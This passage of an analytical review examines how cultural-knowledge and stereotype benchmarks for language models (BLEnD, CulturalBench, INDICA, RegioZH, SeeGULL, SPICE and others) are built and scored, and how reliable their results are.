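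### Easy and Hard versions

The Easy version of CulturalBench presents each question with its four options. The Hard version turns every option into a separate true-or-false question, and a model gets credit only if it judges all four correctly. A model guessing at random would score 25% on the Easy version and 6.25% on the Hard one.

The CulturalBench team had good reason to distrust multiple choice, because a method that ignored the question picked the right answer 40.4% of the time. The method used numerical representations of the words' meanings to calculate how closely each option was associated with the country's name, and always chose the closest match. BLEnD's multiple-choice items may be open to a similar shortcut, since their wrong options come from other countries. A model that connects tacos with Mexico and doner kebabs with Azerbaijan can eliminate both from the North Korean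 street-food question without knowing anything about North Korea.

The Hard version makes this kind of guessing much less effective, but creates a new problem. One item asks what South Africans like to do to relax in both summer and winter. The correct option is going for a braai, which is a kind of barbecue, and one incorrect option is hosting a backyard barbecue. Someone who sees both options can work out which one the writer wanted, but a model given only the second could reasonably call it true.

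Requiring four correct judgments per question also lowers scores sharply. A model that judged 88.5% of the statements correctly, with independent errors, would get all four right for only about 61% of the questions. A Hard score of 61% therefore doesn't mean the model is wrong about 39% of the individual facts.

### What the agreement filter discards

The four-of-five rule removed more than 1,300 of the 3,000 questions. A question could fail because it was badly written, because its writer was mistaken, because people in the country differ, or because most of them had never encountered the custom it concerned. A vote count alone can't separate these cases, so the rule discards genuine variation along with the errors.

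For the United States and the United Kingdom, CulturalBench re-examined the rejected questions to which most checkers had answered that they didn't know. Some of these were about a smaller group than the whole country. People in England, for instance, might be unable to answer a sound question about a Welsh custom. CulturalBench sent such questions to people from the group concerned, such as residents of Wales or African Americans, for a second round of checking.

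They could do this only for those two countries, because Prolific did not let them select people that precisely in most other places. Elsewhere, a question about a regional custom had to be familiar to four of five people from anywhere in the country. The filter is therefore least strict for two countries on which models already perform well.

The second round also helps only when the first group of checkers didn't know the answer, not when they gave conflicting answers. If three Chinese checkers said that tofu pudding is sweet and two said that it is salty, the question would still drop out of the benchmark.

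BLEnD's short-answer format keeps this sort of disagreement. Its most popular answers averaged 3.16 votes out of five, so a four-vote rule would have removed many of its questions. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because people agree more easily when they choose from four options than when they write their own answers. The drawback of BLEnD's approach is that one person's unusual answer counts as much as a national custom. But Myung and colleagues published the vote counts, so others can apply a stricter rule later.

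### What shared questions gain and lose

When questions are shared across countries, a difference between two countries' scores can't result from a difference in subject matter. CulturalBench's mix of topics varies by country, so subject matter could affect how its scores compare. Food accounts for 14 of its 36 questions about Italy, while religion accounts for 10 of its 42 about Israel. A model that scored higher on Italy than on Israel might know more about food than about religion.

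CulturalBench's uneven coverage of subjects is also informative, because it reflects what people thought worth asking about their own culture. Researchers sorted its questions into 17 topics after they were written, while BLEnD's six topics were fixed in advance.

The shared template also excludes whatever is unique to one place. One CulturalBench question is about how diners in a Hong Kong restaurant signal that they want more water for their tea (they take the lid off the teapot). Another is about the alternatives to compulsory military service for South Korean men. BLEnD removed such questions because the other places would have had no answer to compare.

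Even the remaining templates suit some places better than others. When asked for the most popular indoor sport in Ethiopia, three respondents said they didn't know and one said boxing. Across all 500 questions, respondents answered "I don't know" an average of 1.91 times per question in Northern Nigeria and 0.42 times in South Korea. Myung and colleagues found this answer most often in questions about sports and holidays, and suggest that some sports and holidays are little known in certain places.

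In 2026, the BLEnD team used the benchmark for a competition in SemEval, a long-running series of shared tests for language systems. In *SemEval-2026 Task 7*, Ousidhoum, Myung and colleagues (2026) extended BLEnD to 33 combinations of language and place, including Japanese in Japan, Irish in Ireland and four languages in Singapore. A coordinator for each new combination recruited five local speakers, who answered translated or lightly adapted versions of the original questions. For example, a question about school snacks in America was reused for Australia with the country name changed.

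The extension doubled BLEnD's breadth with modest effort, but nobody from the new places wrote any of the questions. Japanese and Irish respondents could answer within the existing topics or say that a question didn't apply, but they couldn't add a topic that the first 16 places had missed. Reusing questions is the main attraction of a shared template because it makes new cultures easy to add, but it is also the main weakness because people from elsewhere have already decided what to ask about them.

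### Early results, and what is left to measure

Myung and colleagues tested 16 models in 2024. On short-answer questions in the local language, the models averaged 79.22% for the United States and 12.18% for Ethiopia. The best model overall, a version of GPT-4 from November 2023, had a gap of 57.34 points between the two countries.

The same model scored 80.95% on South Korea and 49.32% on North Korea, although the two countries share a language. Its scores for Spain and Mexico, which also share a language, were much closer, at 79.00% and 77.45%. Most of its wrong answers about North Korea described life in South Korea, and some used words that only South Koreans use.

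Two other factors, the number of accepted answers and North Korean wording, don't seem enough to explain the Korean gap. A model is more likely to match an answer when respondents gave many different ones, but North Korea had 3.64 accepted answers per question and South Korea had 2.83, which would have favored the North. When asked in English, the model still scored 69.68% on the South and 46.62% on the North, a gap of 23 points.

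The finding is therefore fairly secure, despite doubts about the five North Korean respondents. A benchmark organized by language would not have shown it, because a single "Korean" score would have averaged the two countries.

The same check weakens the comparison between the United States and Ethiopia. American respondents gave an average of 4.38 accepted answers per question and Ethiopians 2.55, so it was easier for a model to match an accepted answer on the American questions. This can't account for a 57-point gap, but it makes the gap's exact size unreliable.

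CulturalBench's results are from slightly newer models. OpenAI's o1, from late 2024, scored 89.6% on the Easy version and 61.4% on the Hard version, while the human score was 92.4% on both. The human checkers had seen all four options together, so the comparison on the Hard version somewhat favors the humans.

Models averaged 20.9% on questions with several correct answers, such as which utensils Chinese people usually use, compared with 49.6% on questions with one. People's scores on the two types differed by only 6.1 points. CulturalBench concludes that models tend to settle on the most typical answer, chopsticks in this example, and reject other correct ones.

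On the Hard version of CulturalBench, models averaged 57.9% on questions about North America and 37.8% on those about the Middle East and West Asia. The questions differed between regions, so the gap could reflect harder questions. But models also do better on well-documented places in BLEnD, which asks the same questions about different places, and this makes uneven knowledge the more likely explanation.

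The multiple-choice formats now do little to distinguish the best models. *CulturalBench* lists GPT-4 at 85.5% on BLEnD, while Ousidhoum and colleagues report that the top two teams in the 2026 competition scored about 98% on the original multiple-choice set. They warn that developers may have trained models on BLEnD, which has been public since 2024, so memorization could explain part of the rise. Either way, that set can no longer separate the best systems. The Easy version of CulturalBench had nearly the same problem by early 2025, when o1, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored within three points of one another.

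Short-answer questions leave more room for improvement. The highest-ranked team in the 2026 competition averaged 59.5% on the new places, and the next two teams averaged 55.1% and 54.4%. GPT-4.1, a 2025 model that the organizers ran with simple instructions, also averaged 59.5%. Despite the same average, the top team scored 10 points higher than GPT-4.1 in Basque but 14 points lower in Singaporean Tamil.

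The highest achievable score on these items is unclear. The organizers accept only exact matches, after allowing for accents and word endings, because they did not want to count a croissant for breakfast as the same as cake or bread. A model, or a sixth local respondent, may therefore lose points for a correct answer in different words. A human score on the same items would help show how much of the missing 40% is due to ignorance.

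Scores on CulturalBench's Hard version from 2024 and early 2025 are too old to show whether it still separates the strongest models. Both benchmarks may remain useful for comparing a model's performance across places after they stop being useful for ranking models. For example, GPT-4.1 scored 85.2% on Singapore and 43.4% on Morocco, both in English.

### The language in which a model is tested

A model may fail a question about Ethiopian food in Amharic because it lacks knowledge of the food or because its Amharic is weak. CulturalBench therefore tests only in English, to measure models' knowledge of places such as Bangladesh without penalizing them for weak command of the local language.

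BLEnD's short-answer items exist in both languages, so the effect is visible. These are the 2024 scores for GPT-4:

| Place | Local language | English |
|---|---|---|
| South Korea | 80.95% | 69.68% |
| Spain | 79.00% | 67.91% |
| China | 77.32% | 70.89% |
| Azerbaijan | 62.05% | 64.61% |
| Northern Nigeria | 45.93% | 37.69% |
| Ethiopia | 25.85% | 45.97% |

Myung and colleagues found that, across all the models, scores were higher in local languages with plenty of online text, such as Spanish and Chinese, than in English, but lower in Azerbaijani, Sundanese and Amharic than in English. GPT-4's result in Hausa is an exception. The higher scores in some local languages may come partly from the scoring, because respondents wrote their answers in the local language and reviewers translated them afterward, so an English answer has to match a translation.

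The test language can also change which model appears best. On questions about China, the Chinese model Qwen1.5-32B scored 79.11% in Chinese, ahead of GPT-4, and 69.30% in English, slightly behind GPT-4. CulturalBench concluded that models from Chinese and European developers had no special advantage on questions about their own regions, but its main test was in English, where such an advantage would be hardest to see.

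CulturalBench includes a small test in Chinese. Volunteers translated the questions about China, Taiwan and Hong Kong, and GPT-4o's Easy score fell from 90.6% to 87.9%, while Qwen 2.5's fell from 85.9% to 79.9%. This is evidence against the idea that English was lowering Qwen's score. However, the subset has only 149 questions, so the drops amount to about four and nine questions. The writers had also developed all of the questions in English while trying to make them hard for an AI model.

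In the 2026 competition, GPT-4.1 scored 60% in English and 41% in Irish on questions about Ireland. On questions about France, it scored 67.4% in English and 78.6% in French. On Singapore, its scores ranged from 65.2% in Tamil to 85.2% in English, though this gap may also reflect real differences between the city's communities, since speakers of each language provided the answers for that language.

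In *The Masked Advantage* (June 2026), Zhang, Fei and colleagues tried to separate whether a model knows a fact from whether it can recall that fact in a particular language. They tested about 80 models in 13 languages. Their multiple-choice questions came from regional exams and other local sources, because they doubted that templates like BLEnD's reflect how cultural knowledge naturally appears. They also included questions that need no local knowledge, and asked both kinds in English and in the local language.

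Their method depends on two comparisons. On culturally neutral questions, the difference between the local language and English shows how well a model handles the language. On culture-specific questions, the difference combines this with any advantage that the local language gives in reaching local knowledge. Subtracting one from the other should leave that advantage:

**knowledge gap = (local − English, culture-specific questions) − (local − English, neutral questions)**

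Raw percentages would not work here because the two sets of questions differ in difficulty. The researchers therefore used the Rasch model, a standard tool in educational testing, which estimates the ability of the test-taker and the difficulty of each question on one scale:

**probability of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))**

Suppose a model has a 70% chance of answering a question correctly in English. The average gaps that Zhang and colleagues found would change its chances in the local language as follows:

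| Local languages | Neutral question | Culture-specific question | Knowledge gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telugu, Nepali | 41% | 64% | 0.95 |
| Arabic, Japanese, Chinese, French | 58% | 74% | 0.77 |

In Telugu or Nepali, switching from English lowers the model's score by 29 points on neutral questions but only 6 on culture-specific ones. The researchers interpret this as a hidden advantage of using the local language, which is outweighed by the model's poor command of it. The knowledge gap was positive in 98% of model-language combinations. Four of the strongest commercial models tested, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6, usually did better on culture-specific questions in the local language than in English, so the advantage was mostly visible without any correction.

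Translation could bias this design's results. The neutral questions began in English and were translated into the other languages, while the culture-specific questions began in the local language and an AI model translated them into English. If translation makes questions even slightly harder, the neutral set will favor English and the culture-specific set will favor the local language. The subtraction then adds these two effects and produces a positive knowledge gap even if the local language has no special advantage. Native speakers removed poor translations, which should reduce the problem, but a good translation can still lose a familiar name or phrase.

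Still, the study gives a good reason not to treat a low score in a local language as proof that a model lacks the knowledge. It also casts doubt on the assumption that testing only in English is equally fair to every culture. On questions about Spain and South Korea, GPT-4 scored about 11 points lower in English than in the local language, while on questions about Ethiopia it scored 20 points higher in English.

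Which score to use depends on the purpose. A developer whose Ethiopian users ask a chatbot for advice in Amharic needs the local-language score, because those users get its Amharic answers even if its English ones are better. A developer deciding how to improve the model needs both scores. A much higher English score suggests that the model needs more training on Amharic, while low scores in both languages suggest that it needs more information about Ethiopia.

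## One country divided into regions: INDICA

BLEnD and CulturalBench give most countries a single set of answers. INDICA, released in January 2026, tests whether this is reasonable for India by comparing answers from five regions.

Madhusudan and colleagues took their subjects from the Outline of Cultural Materials, an index that anthropologists use to organize descriptions of cultures. They chose 18 of its more than 700 subcategories, across eight domains including food, festivals, finance and traffic. GPT-4 proposed eight to ten topics for each subcategory, and the researchers kept two to four. They wrote a few sample questions by hand for each of the 39 topics, had GPT-4 generate more in the same style, and edited the results to remove ambiguity and repetition. This left 611 questions.

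Starting from an index makes a benchmark less likely to miss whole areas of life. But the wording of a question can determine in advance whether regions will agree. One of the handwritten samples asks which side of the road people drive on, which has the same answer throughout India. Another asks for the most unusual local form of transport "that may not be found in other regions", which practically rules out agreement. The share of questions on which regions agree therefore depends partly on how the questions are written.

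The team recruited its five respondents per region through Prolific, and all had lived in their region for more than half their lives. To apply the four-of-five threshold, the team had to decide which answers meant the same thing. GPT-4o judged each case first, and two of the researchers then reviewed them all. The reviewers agreed on every case, which is unusual for so many judgments about free text. Both could see GPT-4o's judgments, which may have drawn them toward the same decisions.

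### What the 39.4% refers to

INDICA's main finding is that all five regions gave the same answer to only 39.4% of questions. The denominator is the 132 questions on which every region had reached an internal consensus, and the regions gave the same answer to 52 of them. The full set of questions divides as follows:

| Result | Questions | Share of 611 |
|---|---|---|
| Consensus in all five regions, same answer | 52 | 8.5% |
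| Consensus in all five regions, different answers | 80 | 13.1% |
| Consensus in one to four regions | 383 | 62.7% |
| No consensus in any region | 96 | 15.7% |

The team dropped the last group, leaving 515 questions and 1,630 regional gold answers.

The 39.4% figure is based on about a fifth of the questions that people answered, and these are probably not typical. Customs that people agree on within each region are more likely to be shared by the whole country, so the selection may make India look more uniform than it is.

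Madhusudan and colleagues also report agreement by domain, from 1.8% (2 of 109 questions) for festivals and rituals to 22.6% (12 of 53) for traffic and transport. All eight rates are below the overall rate of 39.4% because their denominators include every retained question, whether or not all five regions had reached a consensus. Calculated the same way, the overall rate would be 52 of 515, or 10.1%.

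The order of the domains is plausible, since traffic rules are largely national and many festivals are not. When asked about games at harvest festivals, people in the South named *jallikattu*, a bull-taming contest, and people in Central India named kite flying. But for many of the other 98% of festival questions, at least one region had no gold answer, so the 1.8% rate doesn't mean that the regions gave conflicting answers to all of them.

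### Why missing consensus is weak evidence of diversity

Suppose that 80% of people in every region follow the same practice. If a region's five respondents are a random sample, the chance that at least four of them name it is:

**(5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2) + 0.8⁵ = 0.74**

The first term is the chance that exactly four name the practice, and the second is the chance that all five do. The chance that at least four name it in all five regions is 0.74 to the fifth power, or 0.22. INDICA would therefore fail to find a consensus in at least one region 78% of the time, even though four-fifths of people in every region do the same thing.

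| Share of people who follow the practice | Chance of consensus in one region | Chance of consensus in all five |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 19% | 0.02% |
| 60% | 34% | 0.4% |
| 70% | 53% | 4% |
| 80% | 74% | 22% |
| 90% | 92% | 65% |
| 95% | 98% | 89% |

A practice is likely to pass in all five regions only if nearly everyone follows it. Yet a practice that only half of a region follows still has a 19% chance of meeting the threshold and becoming that region's gold answer. The same probabilities apply to CulturalBench's four-of-five filter within each country.

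INDICA's regions reached a consensus in 1,630 of 3,055 possible cases, or 53%. We would expect this rate if 70% of people in each region followed the leading practice on every question. The researchers had told GPT-4 to propose topics on which at least 70% of a cultural group would agree. But agreement can't have been 70% on every question, because all five regions would then have reached a consensus on about 25 questions, and they did so on 132. People in each region probably agree almost completely on some customs and are badly split on others.

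The same reasoning applies to comparisons between regions. Respondents from East India reached a consensus on 276 questions and those from West India on 354, which Madhusudan and colleagues take as a sign that the East is more diverse internally. They may be right, but the same five people answered every question for the East, so one person with unusual habits or a tendency to write vague answers could have lowered its total in every domain.

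### When regions have a consensus and still differ

The 80 questions on which all five regions had a consensus, but not the same one, are stronger evidence. Chance could produce some of these conflicts. If every region were divided between the same two customs in the same proportions, four of the five respondents in the North might happen to follow one custom and four in the South the other. But whatever the proportions, the probability that all five regions would reach a consensus, and not all the same one, is at most about 1.4% per question. Chance would therefore account for at most about eight of the 611 questions.

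The larger problem is that INDICA treats two regions as agreeing only if their gold answers describe exactly the same practice. For fabrics that suit a celebration, "silk" and "silk and cotton" count as different answers. So do "jewelry" and "bangles" as gifts for new parents, although bangles are jewelry. When asked how pilgrims travel, people in the North and Center said trains and buses, while people in the East and West said public or private transport or walking. This also counts as a regional difference, although the second answer includes the first.

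An appendix shows how much the rule matters. GPT-4o, told to accept any idea that all five regions shared, found universal agreement on 75 of 106 questions (71%). Human reviewers applying the strict rule accepted 49 (46%). These counts don't match the 132 and 52 in the main text. Some of GPT-4o's extra matches must also have been mistakes, so 71% is probably too high. Still, a looser but sensible rule could plausibly raise the share of questions with universal agreement from a minority to a majority.

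Requiring all five regions to match is also a demanding test, since a question counts as regional if even one region differs. Each pair of regions agreed on 60% to 68% of the questions for which both had a gold answer. The North and Center were the most alike, and the South and East the least.

INDICA is therefore good evidence that a single national answer would be wrong somewhere in India on many questions, especially about festivals. It is weaker evidence for the claim by Madhusudan and colleagues that everyday cultural knowledge in India is mostly regional, because that result depends on which questions are asked and how closely the answers have to match.

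### Whom 25 respondents can represent

In INDICA, South India consists of five states and three union territories. With five respondents, at least three of these eight had no respondent. The region includes speakers of Tamil, Malayalam, Kannada and Telugu, whose food and festivals also differ.

Smaller social groups are even harder to represent. Suppose a religious minority or a caste makes up 15% of a region. A random sample of five would include none of its members 44% of the time. If it included one and that person gave a different answer, the other four could still set the gold answer. The group's own custom could become the gold answer without support from anyone else only if at least four of the five respondents belonged to the group, which would happen about 0.2% of the time.

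Some of the questions also assume a particular religion. One of the handwritten samples asks what people often offer to deities, which is easy for a Hindu to answer but doesn't fit Muslim practice.

The respondents were not a random sample either. Madhusudan and colleagues acknowledge that Prolific may favor English speakers with good internet access, and that rural customs may differ. The time required probably narrowed the group further, since each person completed 41 forms that took 20 to 67 minutes each, or roughly 14 to 46 hours in total. With groups this small, an apparent difference between two regions could instead reflect differences in class, religion, or whether respondents live in the city or the countryside.

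The 25 respondents' answers can establish that a custom exists, and four matching answers out of five suggest that it is fairly common among people like the respondents. The answers can't show how common it is in the region as a whole, or which people there do something else.

Drawing questions from documents allows a finer geographic division without more respondents. *CARTE* (Almeida Carneiro, Xypolopoulos and colleagues, 2026) covers all 13 regions of metropolitan France with 3,132 multiple-choice questions. Gemini 3 Flash generated the questions from regional documents, two volunteers checked a quarter of the first drafts, and another AI model screened the rest. The volunteers judged 88.8% of the questions they checked to be correct. One of the most common problems was that a question assigned to one region was about France as a whole.

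CARTE's approach works well for subjects such as local industry and transport, which institutions write about. It is less suited to the kind of knowledge INDICA's respondents supplied, such as patting the stomach to show fullness. A document also cannot show whether most people in the region would give the same answer.

### How much the models knew

INDICA has two tests for language models. In the first, each of the 1,630 questions names a region, and the model has to answer in one sentence. Eight models, most of them released in 2025, answered every question 30 times. Gemini 3 Flash, one of the eight, graded the answers as correct, partially correct (half credit) or incorrect.

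| Model | Fully correct | Score with half credit |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL | 20.9% | 51.6% |
| Grok-4 Fast | 19.6% | 52.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 18.6% | 52.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.2% | 50.3% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 16.2% | 50.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 14.9% | 49.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 14.1% | 51.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 13.4% | 51.1% |

The share of fully correct answers, from 13.4% to 20.9%, understates how well the models did. The grader was instructed to give only half credit if an answer added anything to the gold answer, even if the addition was accurate. One model correctly said that students in North India usually stay in their classroom while the teachers move, but it lost half a point for adding that some secondary schools do things differently. The researchers examined 100 partially correct answers from Claude Sonnet 4.5. Of these, 89 included extra information, one left information out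 and ten did both.

Half credit can also be too generous, because a model that lists several plausible items will often include the right one by luck. For a question about the jewelry men in Central India wear every day, the gold answer was rings. Qwen3-VL listed a chain, a wristwatch, and sometimes a ring or thread, and received half a point.

Between 61% and 75% of each model's answers were partially correct and earned 0.5 points each, so the scores are bound to be near 50%. If partial answers earn 0.3 points, the models score between 36% and 39%, and at 0.7 points they score between 63% and 67%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 moves from joint fifth place to first between those two settings. The test therefore can't rank these models, and it gives only a rough measure of their knowledge. It also lacks a human score, such as how well a sixth person from the same region would match the gold answers.

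Each of the eight models performed about equally well on every region, with the share of fully correct answers varying by only three to five percentage points. A difference between regions appeared when the question didn't name a region.

### Which India a model chooses by default

The second test has 79 multiple-choice questions about "Indian cultural practices", drawn from cases where at least three regions had different gold answers. The options are the regional answers without the region names, so a model's choices indicate which region's customs it treats as typical of India.

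Every model chose Central and North Indian answers more often than random choice would predict, and almost all chose answers from the East and West less often. Madhusudan and colleagues report an excess of 30–40% for the Center and North in their abstract, but their detailed results show an average of 37% for the Center and only 21% for the North. The West had the largest shortfall, at 27%.

This lean is consistent in direction, but its reported statistical significance is overstated. The test treats about 2,370 choices per model as independent, but they come from asking 79 questions 30 times each. If a model always gave the same answer to a question, the real sample would be 79, and the largest test statistic would fall from 209 to about 7, below the 9.5 needed for significance at the usual 5% level. Models vary their answers, so the correct statistic is somewhere between 7 and 209. The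 agreement among eight models adds less evidence than it seems to, because they all answered the same 79 questions.

Favoring some regions isn't necessarily an error, either. The question is about India as a whole, so a model might reasonably answer with the most widespread practice. This would favor the North and Center, which agree with each other more than any other pair of regions. But it doesn't explain the shortfall for the West, whose answers also match those of the Center and North fairly often.

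Madhusudan and colleagues suggest that the cause is the large amount of Hindi text online and the influence of Hindi-language media, including Bollywood, but they did not test this. The explanation fits with Hindi being most widely spoken in the North and Center. However, Bollywood is based in Mumbai, which is in the region the models chose least relative to chance.

### One language in five places: RegioZH

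Treating a language as uniform can hide regional differences, just as treating a country as uniform can. *RegioZH* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tests how well models understand Chinese expressions from Mainland China, Taiwan, Hong Kong, Singapore and Malaysia. Three people familiar with each local variety wrote the items, and 2,607 remained after three specialists in Chinese linguistics reviewed them.

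In a typical item, someone makes a remark in a conversation, and the model has to pick out every reply that shows an understanding of it, or every reply that doesn't. For example, a person recalls always ordering a *ti qiu* at the coffee shop as a child. The words literally mean "kick ball", but in Singapore and Malaysia they can also refer to Milo, a chocolate malt drink. A reply about how naughty it was to play football in a coffee shop would be a misunderstanding.

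| Place | People | Average of 11 models | DeepSeek-V3.1 | GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | 83.4% | 60.9% | 81.9% | 77.6% |
| Mainland China | 85.6% | 58.1% | 78.8% | 81.0% |
| Malaysia | 78.1% | 54.2% | 73.6% | 71.9% |
| Hong Kong | 81.5% | 39.4% | 80.8% | 61.5% |
| Singapore | 79.5% | 31.5% | 42.7% | 57.7% |

DeepSeek-V3.1 averages 71.6% across the five places and GPT-5.1 averages 69.9%, but DeepSeek leads by 19 points on Hong Kong and GPT-5.1 leads by 15 points on Singapore. Both are 2025 models, so the scores are less useful for judging current systems than for showing how a single score for "Chinese" can hide large differences between places.

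The items differ from place to place, so, as in CulturalBench, some places may have harder items than others. The human scores help to check this, since people scored only four points lower on Singapore than on Taiwan, while the average model scored 29 points lower. However, a model has to select every correct option to get credit, and the number of correct options varies between places. When Zheng and colleagues adjusted for this, the models' gap narrowed by about a third, to about 19 points.

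INDICA asked people in every region the same questions, so it can show how much the regions have in common, which RegioZH can't do for its five varieties because it deliberately looked for local expressions.

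## Stereotypes collected in two ways: SeeGULL and SPICE

SeeGULL and SPICE allow a closer comparison than the benchmarks discussed so far, which differ in subject matter as well as breadth. Overlapping teams at Google Research published both in 2023, and both list pairs of a group and an attribute, such as "Italian, gangsters". SeeGULL covers people from 178 countries, while SPICE contains stereotypes known to people in one country, India.

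Researchers use such lists to test whether a model repeats stereotypes. One common test gives the model two sentences, such as "The Punjabi person bought a cake" and "The alcoholic person bought a cake", and has it judge whether the second follows from the first. The correct answer is that the second sentence neither follows from the first nor contradicts it. A model that judges that it follows has treated being Punjabi as evidence of alcoholism. The test can only detect stereotypes that are on the list, so a model may do well because the list omits the ones it has learned.

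### SeeGULL: models propose and people check

Language models pick up stereotypes from their training text. This is usually a problem, but Jha, Davani and colleagues (2023), in *SeeGULL*, used it as a way to collect them:

1. They took 100 known stereotypes about nationalities from earlier research, 70 of them from a 1951 study, and smaller sets about American and Indian states.
2. They showed these to three language models (PaLM, GPT-3 and T0), two at a time, and had the models produce more. Longer lists of examples made the output less varied.
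3. After removing duplicates and anything that didn't concern a country or state, they had 80,977 candidates.
4. They ranked the candidates by how distinctive each attribute was for its group, and kept the top 1,000 for each of eight world regions.
5. Three people living in the region said whether they knew each candidate as a stereotype, regardless of whether they believed it.

The ranking in step 4 adapts a formula from search engines:

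**salience = frequency of the attribute for the country × rarity of the attribute in the region**

If the models called people from every European country friendly, "friendly" would score low for all of them. "Gangsters" scored high for Italians because the models seldom applied it to people from neighboring countries. The cut-off of 1,000 per region largely determined SeeGULL's size, so its total is not an estimate of how many stereotypes exist.

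Of the pairs about nationalities, 7,750 were recognized by at least one of three raters, but only 1,171 were recognized by all three. One vote out of three is a much looser rule than CulturalBench's four out of five. Jha and colleagues published the individual ratings so that users could choose their own threshold.

The locations of SeeGULL's raters were far less varied than the groups they judged. The 89 raters were in 16 countries, and the only ones in sub-Saharan Africa were three people in Kenya. The ratings of stereotypes about Nigerians or Cameroonians therefore show what a few people in Kenya had heard.

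For seven of the regions, Jha and colleagues also recruited raters who identified with the region but lived in North America. None of the three raters in South Asia recognized "Indian, smell bad" as a stereotype, but all three in North America did. For each of these regions, at least 10% of the stereotypes were known only to the raters in North America.

SeeGULL's method may be harder to repeat with current models. For *AfriStereo*, Le Beux, Audu and colleagues (2025) collected 1,163 stereotypes from 107 people in Senegal, Kenya and Nigeria, then tried to extend the list with language models. GPT-5, Claude and Gemini had safeguards that prevented these models from generating negative content, so the team used DeepSeek-V3.

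### SPICE: people in India write their own

SPICE, described in *Building Socio-culturally Inclusive Stereotype Resources with Community Engagement* (Dev, Goyal and colleagues, 2023), began with an open-ended survey that asked students in India to write down between 5 and 15 stereotypes they knew, about any kind of group. The researchers chose one urban and one suburban site in each of four regions: Delhi and Haryana in the north, Orissa in the east, Maharashtra in the west and Andhra Pradesh in the south. A local coordinator in each region contacted colleges and helped distribute the survey.

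The team sent 100 surveys to each site and accepted 655 responses, between 69 and 93 per site. After cleaning, they had just over 2,000 different stereotypes. For each one, SPICE records how many people wrote it, with breakdowns by region, gender, religion and caste.

These counts can show where a stereotype is familiar. All 24 people who described Gujaratis as business people were in Maharashtra, which borders Gujarat. Other clusters are harder to interpret. Of the 18 people who described Hindus as devotional, 17 were at the urban site in Andhra Pradesh. This may be a local stereotype, but the coordinators sent the survey link through email and message groups, and some students may have discussed their answers.

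### Ten stereotypes in common

In *Building Stereotype Repositories with LLMs and Community Engagement for Scale and Depth*, Dev, Jha and colleagues (2023) compared the two lists, which then had about 8,000 and 2,000 entries. At most ten stereotypes appeared in both. These examples show how the lists differ:

| SeeGULL | SPICE |
|---|---|
| Indian, vegetarian | Jain, vegetarian; Brahmin, vegetarians; Punjabi, non-vegetarians |
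| Gujarati, trader | Gujarati, businessman; Gujarati, baniya |
| Chinese, very good at math; Taiwanese, good at math; Pakistani, bad at math | Asian, good at math |
| Indian, smelly | (none) |

SPICE divides a national stereotype about vegetarianism by religion, caste and state, and its entry for Punjabis contradicts the national one. SeeGULL makes finer distinctions in stereotypes about mathematics, because the students in India who contributed to SPICE grouped all Asians together. Each list is more detailed about the groups its method was designed to cover.

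The comparison counted near-synonyms such as "trader" and "businessman" as different, which makes the overlap look smaller than it is. *Baniya* is another word for a merchant, and also the name of a caste. Dev and colleagues acknowledge that both lists contain many such repetitions.

Ivetta, Palombini and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Data Collection for Latin-American Community-sourced Evaluation of Stereotypes (LACES)*, matched attributes by meaning instead, using numerical representations of the text. They compared LACES with SeeGULL and four other lists, and found that only about 30% of the attributes in LACES and 20% of those in SeeGULL had no counterpart in the other lists. The matching ignored which group an attribute describes, so these figures can't replace the count of ten, but they suggest that matching by exact wording exaggerates the differences between lists.

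Matching by meaning can also group terms that mean different things. The software behind AfriStereo put "strong", "strong faith" and "strong headed" in one cluster, although the first is about power, the second about religion and the third about stubbornness.

The choice of groups limited the overlap further. SeeGULL kept only the names of countries and states, so "Jain, vegetarian" could not have appeared in it. Most of its entries also concern people whom Indian students had little reason to mention, such as Norwegians or Peruvians. The SPICE team found only 17 Indian state identities that were also in SeeGULL or an older Indian list, and those two lists together had 33 stereotypes about them. Outside these 17 groups, most of the possible matches were about nationalities. Far fewer than 8,000 pairs could have matched, so ten matches is a less negligible overlap than it sounds.

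SPICE added more than 140 stereotypes to the earlier 33 for those same 17 groups. Because this comparison holds the groups constant, it is better evidence of SPICE's depth than the small overlap, though some of the additions may be synonyms.

The comparison also can't show which stereotypes the language models had learned. They may have produced some about Jains or Brahmins that the team then filtered out. Dev and colleagues explain that they restricted the groups because raters had to be familiar with each one and suitable raters were hard to find for smaller groups, so the limit came at least partly from the human checking.

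A later African dataset shows a similar gap in the groups covered. Verma, Ammah and colleagues (2026), in *SAFARI*, interviewed 410 people by phone in Ghana, Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa. The Swahili part of their dataset shares only four group names with the Swahili part of a multilingual version of SeeGULL, and adds 168 others. This comparison doesn't depend on how people phrased the attributes.

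### Confirming a stereotype and volunteering one

SeeGULL's annotators judged statements that a model had written, while SPICE's respondents supplied stereotypes themselves. The SPICE team argue that annotators can only confirm or reject what researchers show them, so they can't add a stereotype that is missing from the list, even if many of them know it.

Asking people to volunteer stereotypes has a different weakness, because most people recognize far more than they can think of in half an hour, and SPICE let them write no more than 15. The stereotype of Gujaratis as business people had one of the highest counts among SPICE's published examples, yet only 24 people mentioned it, less than 4% of respondents. Many of the others would probably have recognized it if asked. Because SPICE's counts depend on what comes to mind, SeeGULL's votes are closer to a measure of which stereotypes people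 know, though only three people rated each pair.

Examples in a survey can influence the answers people give. SPICE's survey explained what a stereotype is with several examples, including "Jains are vegetarian". The same pair later illustrated SPICE's depth in the comparison with SeeGULL. The team rejected responses that repeated more than two stereotypes from the instructional videos, so a response that repeated one or two could still be accepted. The pair may well be a common stereotype, but its presence in SPICE is weak evidence that people would have named it without seeing the example.

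People may also be reluctant to confirm unflattering statements about themselves. Ivetta and colleagues asked 83 people, mostly from Latin America, to rate how well known various associations were in their region, from 1 to 5. For their own nationality, ratings averaged 4.27 for positive attributes and 3.51 for negative ones, compared with 3.53 and 3.43 for other nationalities. The raters in South Asia who did not recognize "Indian, smell bad" may therefore have been unaware of it or unwilling to endorse it. Not everyone is reluctant, however, since some Muslim respondents to SPICE wrote down the stereotype that Muslims are terrorists.

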